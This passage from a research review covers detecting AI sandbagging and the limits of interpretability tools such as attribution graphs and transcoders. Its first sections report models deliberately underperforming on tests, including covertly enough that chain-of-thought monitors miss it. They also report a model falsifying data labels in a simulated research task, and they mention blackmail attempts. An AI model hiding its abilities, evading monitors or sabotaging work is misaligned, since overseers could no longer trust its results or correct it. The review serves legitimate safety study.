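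In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct worked answer from a test restored its full performance on that test, which revealed that it was sandbagging. The team now classified Cedar and Maple correctly but became less sure about Oak, because there was no time to train Oak on the one test where it sandbagged. The researchers later found that this training would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points.

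An improvement after training doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. Baobab also gained 10 points on hard science questions after the same kind of training. The password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so much of its 35-point gain was probably ordinary improvement. Further training is therefore better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. The game is also too small to estimate a detection rate, because it had only one blue team and two sandbagging models, both built from the same Llama model.

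The training also depends on a supervisor who knows the right answers. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* describes experiments in which a weaker supervisor guided the training. With a very weak supervisor, training recovered only 36% of the model's hidden ability on maths, down from 88%, and 60% on science, down from 99%. In some runs, the model learned to answer correctly during training but could still sandbag afterwards.

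### Evidence from production models

Most evidence that production models can sandbag comes from experiments in which researchers told them to. For example, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus selectively underperformed on tests of dangerous abilities when van der Weij and colleagues prompted them to. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, describes that experiment and another in which nobody told the model to fail. Instead, researchers gave it the goal of advancing mathematics and warned that developers wouldn't deploy it if it got more than half the answers right. The model scored lower with the warning than without it, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. This is closer to spontaneous sandbagging, but the researchers supplied both the goal and the threat to that goal.

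OpenAI also used instructions to elicit sandbagging in its tests of GPT-6 Astra. When Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol were told to sandbag on questions about dangerous knowledge, both models' scores fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When they were also told to avoid detection, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors but nearly all of Sol's. On the same questions, the first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring caught almost none of either model's deliberate errors. OpenAI writes that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

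Those results concern what Astra can do, and there is less evidence about what it does unprompted. AISI found no cases of Astra sabotaging AI safety research unprompted. In a simulated research task by Apollo Research, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Falsifying labels is sabotage rather than hiding an ability, but a model could do either to mislead its developers. Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on the setting, so Apollo doesn't treat the low rate of misbehaviour as strong evidence that the model is aligned.

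Transformer quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as saying he is "very worried" that Astra is sandbagging on safety tasks it doesn't like. He is well placed to notice, but this is only a suspicion.

All of this is grade 0 evidence.

### Whether model organisms are a fair test

Nearly all evidence about the internals of sandbagging comes from models that researchers trained or told to sandbag. These models may use a much simpler mechanism than a model that sandbags unprompted. A password-locked model, for example, only has to detect a cue and give worse answers, which requires no goal and no representation of what its score will lead to. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that such models may be easier to restore to full performance by training than models that sandbag because of goals of their own.

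Some of the results support the objection. The model that Gan and colleagues trained leaned towards one letter, while Claude Opus 5 avoided the right answers almost perfectly when told to. Tan and colleagues trained five password-locked Mistral models in the same way with different random seeds. The single-layer edit worked on three and failed on two, so their mechanisms varied. If such similar models can differ that much, a mechanism found in one is weak evidence about a frontier model. But the same edit usually worked whether the sandbagging came from an instruction, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so the mechanism may not depend entirely on how researchers produce the behaviour.

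The usual defence of model organisms is that researchers know which ones are sandbagging. They can use the password to measure how much ability a model is hiding, and benign models to identify false alarms. The blue team in the auditing game was wrong about four of the five models, and nobody could have told it so if these had been production models.

Password-locked models, which are trained to perform well only when the prompt contains a password, are useful for testing sandbagging detection tools, but they are weak evidence of how a frontier model would sandbag. If a tool fails on one of these models, it has a real weakness, but success may only show that the tool can detect password locks.

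An open model that sandbags because of an incentive in its prompt would be a useful intermediate case. Researchers could find the direction $v$ from runs where they tell the model to fail, then make the single-layer edit in runs where the prompt contains only the incentive. If accuracy recovered, the two kinds of sandbagging would probably share at least the step that the edit changes. If it didn't, instructed sandbagging would be a poor guide to the kind that auditors worry about.

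## Why these behaviours are hard to explain, and whether they can be

Researchers can change several of these behaviours in a frontier model without being able to describe the computation behind them. One proposed reason is that interpretability tools leave out parts of the computation or misrepresent it. Others are that the behaviours are long and loosely defined, and that most frontier models have closed weights. Some critics doubt that a short, faithful explanation of such a model exists.

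### How much the graphs cover

Anthropic's two circuit-tracing papers of March 2025 each give a coverage figure for attribution graphs. Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried with Claude 3.5 Haiku. That figure is their own impression, which they call difficult to quantify, and the examples they published are cases where the method succeeded.

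The other figure is how often the replacement model predicts the same next token as the original. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports 50% for a small research model with 18 layers. This measurement used only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident. That filters out easy tokens, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. The figure doesn't apply to Haiku. Haiku's transcoder had three times as many features, but its reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the small model, so its replacement model may well match Haiku's predictions less often.

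Attribution graphs also vary in how much of the explanation runs through error nodes. In one graph, 80% of the input to the important nodes came from features rather than error nodes, but only 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt.

Pruning a graph until a person can read it makes it even less complete. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. The default pruning setting reduced the graph to 55 nodes and the score to 0.70, and a stricter setting reduced them to 27 nodes and 0.58. The simplified diagrams in the papers are smaller still. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the output these diagrams account for, because the diagrams leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that detect a maths prompt.

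All these figures are from March 2025, and newer transcoders may do better.

### One prompt at a time

Each graph describes only one prompt, while a general algorithm has to cover many. Transcoders offer a way to generalise, because the connections between their features are the same for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues call these connections global weights, but found most of them hard to interpret. Millions of features share the residual stream, so nearly all of them are connected, including many pairs that are never active together.

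They tried to filter out the meaningless connections by rescaling each weight $V_{ij}$ from feature $i$ to feature $j$ according to how the two features' activations $a_i$ and $a_j$ occur together:

$$V'_{ij}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

If two features are never active together, $\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]$ is 0, so the formula gives their connection a weight of 0. This removes a lot of noise, but it also removes real suppression, because a feature that always prevents another from activating is never active at the same time as it.

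Global weights worked much better on a narrow task. When Ameisen and colleagues looked only at features active on sums of two numbers below 100, most of the connections made sense. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both feed a feature for numbers ending in 5. This is some evidence that the tools can go beyond explaining single prompts, at least for arithmetic.

Features can also be too specific to generalise. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became more specific as the transcoder grew. A larger transcoder therefore reconstructs the model better on each prompt but makes prompts somewhat harder to compare.

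### Why a head attends where it does

Attribution graphs take attention patterns as given, so for some prompts they leave out everything of interest. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. According to the graph, the model answered "B" because of a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)". The graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. The researchers then found three features that seem to mark the correct option, and interventions showed that these features matter, but the researchers could only guess how attention uses them.

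The obvious remedy is to explain each attention score in terms of features too. A head's score for reading from position $j$ while at position $i$ is, apart from scaling, a product of the two residual streams. If each stream is a sum of features $f$ with activations $a$, the score becomes

$$s_{ij}=\sum_{p}\sum_{q} a_p^{(i)}\,a_q^{(j)}\; f_p^{\top} W_{QK}\, f_q$$

where $W_{QK}$ is the head's matrix for comparing queries with keys. Every feature at one position pairs with every feature at the other. Haiku's transcoder has an average of 235 active features per token, which gives about 55,000 pairs for one head and one pair of positions. Several heads may also share a job, in which case none of them makes sense alone.

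Attention can be explained in some cases. Researchers have traced what attention heads match on in the labelling circuit in Qwen3-4B, in the off-by-one addition circuit in Gemma-2 9B, and in the transfer of a rhyme plan in Gemma-3-27B. In each case they already had a specific question and a set of matched prompts. They still lack a method for finding what heads match on without starting from a hypothesis, and nobody yet has a good hypothesis about what determines which parts of a long transcript a model rereads.

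### Missing and silent features

Error nodes are most common on unusual text, which is also where safety researchers most want an explanation. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a harmful request in scrambled spelling, and it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

A graph also shows only active features, although a mechanism can depend on a feature being inactive. To explain why Haiku answers a question about Michael Jordan instead of declining, researchers have to notice that its default "can't answer" features are off. They found these features by comparing that prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin". The gates in Gemma3-27B, whose suppression lets the model report an injected thought, would be just as easy to miss in a graph of a single run.

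Both problems make graphs incomplete but not wrong. A researcher can see how much influence the error nodes have and look for silent features by comparing prompts.

### Steps that a transcoder skips

A more serious worry is that a graph can be complete and still describe the wrong computation. In 2026, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* made this argument with a toy network whose algorithm the researchers had written by hand. Its four inputs are each +1 or −1, and it computes

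$$(a \text{ XOR } b)\ \text{AND}\ (c \text{ XOR } d)$$

where XOR means that exactly one of the two is +1. Neurons in the first layer detect whether each pair differs. A neuron in the second layer reads their outputs and responds only if both pairs differ. If the researchers remove that neuron, the network can't produce the answer.

They then trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers perfectly but used no second-layer features, so its explanation left out the second step. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table, with one feature for each of the four inputs that make the statement true, and wrote the final answer directly into the second layer's output.

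The training objective favours skipping the intermediate step whenever a shortcut reconstructs the activations equally well, because it penalises each active feature roughly in proportion to the length of its concatenated output vectors. A feature that writes with strength 1 to one layer incurs a penalty of about 1. If it also writes with strength 1 to a second layer, the penalty rises to $\sqrt{1^2+1^2}\approx 1.41$, whereas a separate feature for the second layer would bring the total to 2.

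The evidence from real language models is indirect, because nobody knows their true circuits. In GPT-2 Small, a cross-layer transcoder had over three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. Transcoders trained to write to only one layer each did not show this pattern. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all contributions in the cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers.

In one comparison, Ameisen and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders shortened the average path through a graph from 3.7 steps to 2.3. They counted this as an advantage because shorter paths are easier to read, but noted that on a prompt about Copenhagen, the shorter graph hid that features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other.

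Faithfulness was tested by making the same change in the original model and in the replacement model, with error nodes included. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8). The discrepancies grew with each further layer, especially in the size of the effects. Larger transcoders did slightly worse, so scaling up reduces the reconstruction error without making the mechanism more faithful.

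This bias doesn't undermine the Dallas result much. It removes intermediate steps, so it can't easily explain why "Texas" appeared as one, and swapping Texas for California changed the answer in Haiku itself. The direct path from Dallas to Austin is more doubtful, because a biased transcoder would produce that kind of shortcut past the middle step. Someone could test the direct path by holding Haiku's Texas features fixed, changing only Dallas, and seeing whether "Austin" becomes less likely.

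### Long behaviours with broad names

Even a perfect graph would explain only one token. Lindsey and colleagues say that, when the method works, a trained person usually grasps the overall picture of a graph within one to two hours. At an hour each, reading the graphs for an agent's 50,000-token transcript would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work, and the graphs would still have to be joined together.

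Researchers don't need to explain every sentence in a chain of thought. Resampling experiments suggest that a few sentences determine much of where it goes, and researchers could start with those. Other behaviours involve very little text. When a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number but the system prompt rewarded even ones, the model answered "42", and that answer is nearly the whole behaviour. Length is a convincing reason why long-horizon planning is unexplained, but a poor one for a model's knowledge of who trained it, which fits in a one-word answer.

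One name for a behaviour can also cover several mechanisms. In Gemma3-27B, noticing an injected thought and naming it depend largely on different parts of the model. Function vectors for the same relation differ between prompt formats, and Gemma 2 2B both plans and improvises on similar programming problems. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel mechanisms on almost every prompt they examined, some cooperating and some competing. If "planning" covers several mechanisms, a search for a single planning circuit will fail however good the tools are.

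There is also evidence that models reuse features. In Haiku, some features for adding numbers are active even in very different texts that require a sum, and some features work across languages. A broad name is therefore a reason to divide a behaviour before studying it, as the gate experiments did, but not to expect endless variety.

### Closed weights

Most developers of frontier models don't publish the weights, so outsiders can't use probes, patching or lenses on them. They can work on open models, and the software for this has improved. *circuit-tracer* builds attribution graphs for models that already have transcoders and lets users intervene on the features. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library for training cross-layer transcoders and building graphs from them. Training transcoders still takes a lot of compute. Barez and colleagues write that it can take thousands of GPU-hours for a 9-billion-parameter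 model, and they consider frontier scale intractable for now.

The design of many recent models is another obstacle. They replace each MLP block with a set of smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Patching an activation can change which experts the later layers use, so the experimenter can't easily separate the effect of the activation from the effect of using different experts.

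Closed weights explain why so few frontier results have been independently replicated, but they can't be the main reason the behaviours are unexplained. Anthropic's researchers have full access to Claude, yet most of their results on its recent versions are still at grade 2.

### The case that no short explanation exists

All the causes so far assume that there is an explanation to find. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) questions that assumption. Its main argument goes roughly like this:

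1. A large model is a complex system, in which huge numbers of parts influence each other weakly. Scientists rarely explain such systems from the smallest parts up. Meteorologists, for example, don't track individual molecules.
2. A frontier model's abilities are stored in terabytes of weights.
3. An explanation has to be short enough for a person to grasp, which means about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte.
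4. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, engineers could probably build a vastly smaller model that did the same things.
5. A short description has to leave out edge cases. Much of a model's complexity exists to handle these, and they are often where the risks are.

A description of the model can therefore be short or faithful, but probably not both. The commentary also cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules were enough to detect a pedestrian in an image, someone would have solved that problem long ago.

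Counting supports part of this argument. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so there are fewer than $2^{8001}$ descriptions that long or shorter. There are about $2^{8\times 10^{12}}$ possible one-terabyte files, so almost none of them have such a description. But a trained network is not a randomly chosen file, and the argument works only if trained networks in particular lack such short descriptions.

The third premise looks weakest. People use explanations much longer than a paragraph by looking up the part they need, and most questions about a model concern one behaviour. The fourth is true of a model's whole behaviour, but it needn't be true of a single procedure. Three steps describe how an induction head continues a repeated sequence, whatever the tokens are. An account of how a model looks up capital cities need not list the capitals, so it could be short even if the list can't be compressed.

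In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) searched for the part of a model's computational graph, at a given size, that best approximates the full output. In a variety of models, a small part, mostly in early layers, was enough to reconstruct the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. This suggests that a model doesn't need the whole graph for its main predictions. The finding doesn't refute the fifth premise, because edge cases may depend on the rest of the graph, and even a small set of components still needs an explanation.

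The gate circuit is a better test of the first premise. The hundreds of thousands of weak "evidence carriers" in Gemma3-27B are the kind of system the commentary describes, but they act largely through about 200 gates, whose role can be stated in a sentence or two. That summary accounts for most of the detections, though it can't be used to predict which concepts the model will miss.

The fifth premise is the best supported. The formula for the labelling circuit became less accurate on longer prompts, and the graph of the scrambled request consisted mostly of error nodes. This premise matters most when someone wants to show that a model does not contain something. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of the computation and finds no circuit for deception, when the circuit could be in the other 70%. Lindsey and colleagues concede that finding no problems with their method would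 be only very modest evidence that a model is safe.

A partial account can still be useful. For example, one good intervention is enough to find out whether recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues also argue that starting from small parts reveals mechanisms they wouldn't have guessed, such as Haiku's rhyme plan at the line break.

Besides the argument in principle, AI Frontiers cites the poor track record of interpretability research, calling its returns "roughly nonexistent". In one example, researchers took months to find a group of components involved in a single task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. In another, Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025 after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users'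 messages.

That judgement was harsh in May 2025 and is harder to defend now that researchers have traced the gate circuit and removed the directions that helped keep Claude Sonnet 4.5 from attempting blackmail. But the commentary does support some work on internals, and recommends starting from patterns of activity across many neurons and using them to steer a model. Much of the recent evidence on frontier models, including the blackmail experiment, is closer to this approach than to reverse engineering.

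### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much explanation to aim for, and Barez and colleagues describe two positions in their survey. Neel Nanda and colleagues take the pragmatic one. They argued in 2025 that research can make advanced AI safer without a full understanding of how models work. They want researchers to choose tasks that can be measured on today's models and that stand in for a future problem, and then use whatever method works, even if that doesn't involve looking inside the model.

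One example is an exercise in which researchers gave a model a hidden goal and had several teams try to discover it. The exercise simulates the search for a goal that nobody planted, and it let the researchers compare the teams' methods. Another is the steering vector that suppresses evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. It is useful to testers, but it doesn't explain how the model recognises a test.

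Leo Gao argued for the ambitious programme in the same year. A partial account can't rule out a hidden failure, so he wants researchers to keep working towards complete explanations that predict what a model will do. He admits that current tools fall far short. He proposes measuring progress with tests of whether features and circuits are faithful, starting with lenient tests and moving to stricter ones as the methods improve. Some researchers try to make the task easier by training models with sparser connections, though this explains only the new models, not the ones already in use.

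Barez and colleagues rate pragmatic work as quick to have an effect and easy to scale, with medium robustness if a model is deceptive. They rate ambitious work as slow and hard to scale but highly robust to deception, and they don't choose between the two. The robustness rating for ambitious work is more a hope than a finding, because they also say that its results come mainly from small, controlled settings.

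Explanations of small networks can also need revision. Between 2023 and 2025, three teams in turn explained how small networks learn group operations (a family of mathematical operations that includes modular addition). The second team found the first team's explanation incomplete, and the third found both earlier explanations incomplete.

The survey's discussion of open problems is cautious about both programmes. It says mechanistic analysis will probably remain indispensable in the near term, because it can diagnose failures that behavioural tests miss, but is unlikely to solve AI safety alone. It also says that waiting for complete understanding before deployment could be impractical, and suggests that developers rely on well-defined practical thresholds except where the stakes are high. Much of the field, it adds, rests on the largely untested assumption that understanding a model makes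 it safer.

The choice affects which behaviours researchers will explain. A pragmatic researcher can stop once a steering vector works reliably, which is grade 2. If most of the field stops there, evaluation awareness and sandbagging could become easier to control without being much better explained than they are now.

### Automated interpretability agents

If a shortage of labour is what limits progress, language models could do the work. In the classic automated method, one model reads texts on which a feature is active and proposes a label. Another model uses the label to predict where the feature will be active in new text, and the label is scored on how well those predictions match the feature's actual activity. Newer agents choose their own tools, such as probes, patching and circuit discovery, and decide what to try next.

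This would help most with the number of graphs and features, but checking the results also takes labour. Barez and colleagues suggest, as an example, that experts review a random 5% of automated explanations. For the 30 million features in Haiku's transcoder, that would be 1.5 million explanations, or 25,000 hours of review at a minute each. One model's errors are also less independent than those of different human researchers, because a model with a blind spot repeats the same mistake on every feature it labels.

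Interventions are easier to trust than labels for features. If an agent claims that a feature makes a model choose "42", it can suppress the feature and count how often the model still chooses "42", and a person can repeat the test. Agents could run thousands of these experiments, for example by varying the clues in a blackmail scenario one at a time. The results would still be limited by the tools. If a transcoder leaves out a step, an agent using it would miss that step just as a person would.

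The evidence from 2026 is discouraging so far. Barez and colleagues cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which mechanistic tools gave interpretability agents no clear gain. The tools included activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Access to the internals apparently added little to what agents could learn by prompting the model and reading its answers. If the main shortage were labour, tireless agents with these tools should have had a clearer advantage. However, current agents may just be bad at using the tools, and a comparison with human experts given the same tools and time would help to show whether that explains the result.
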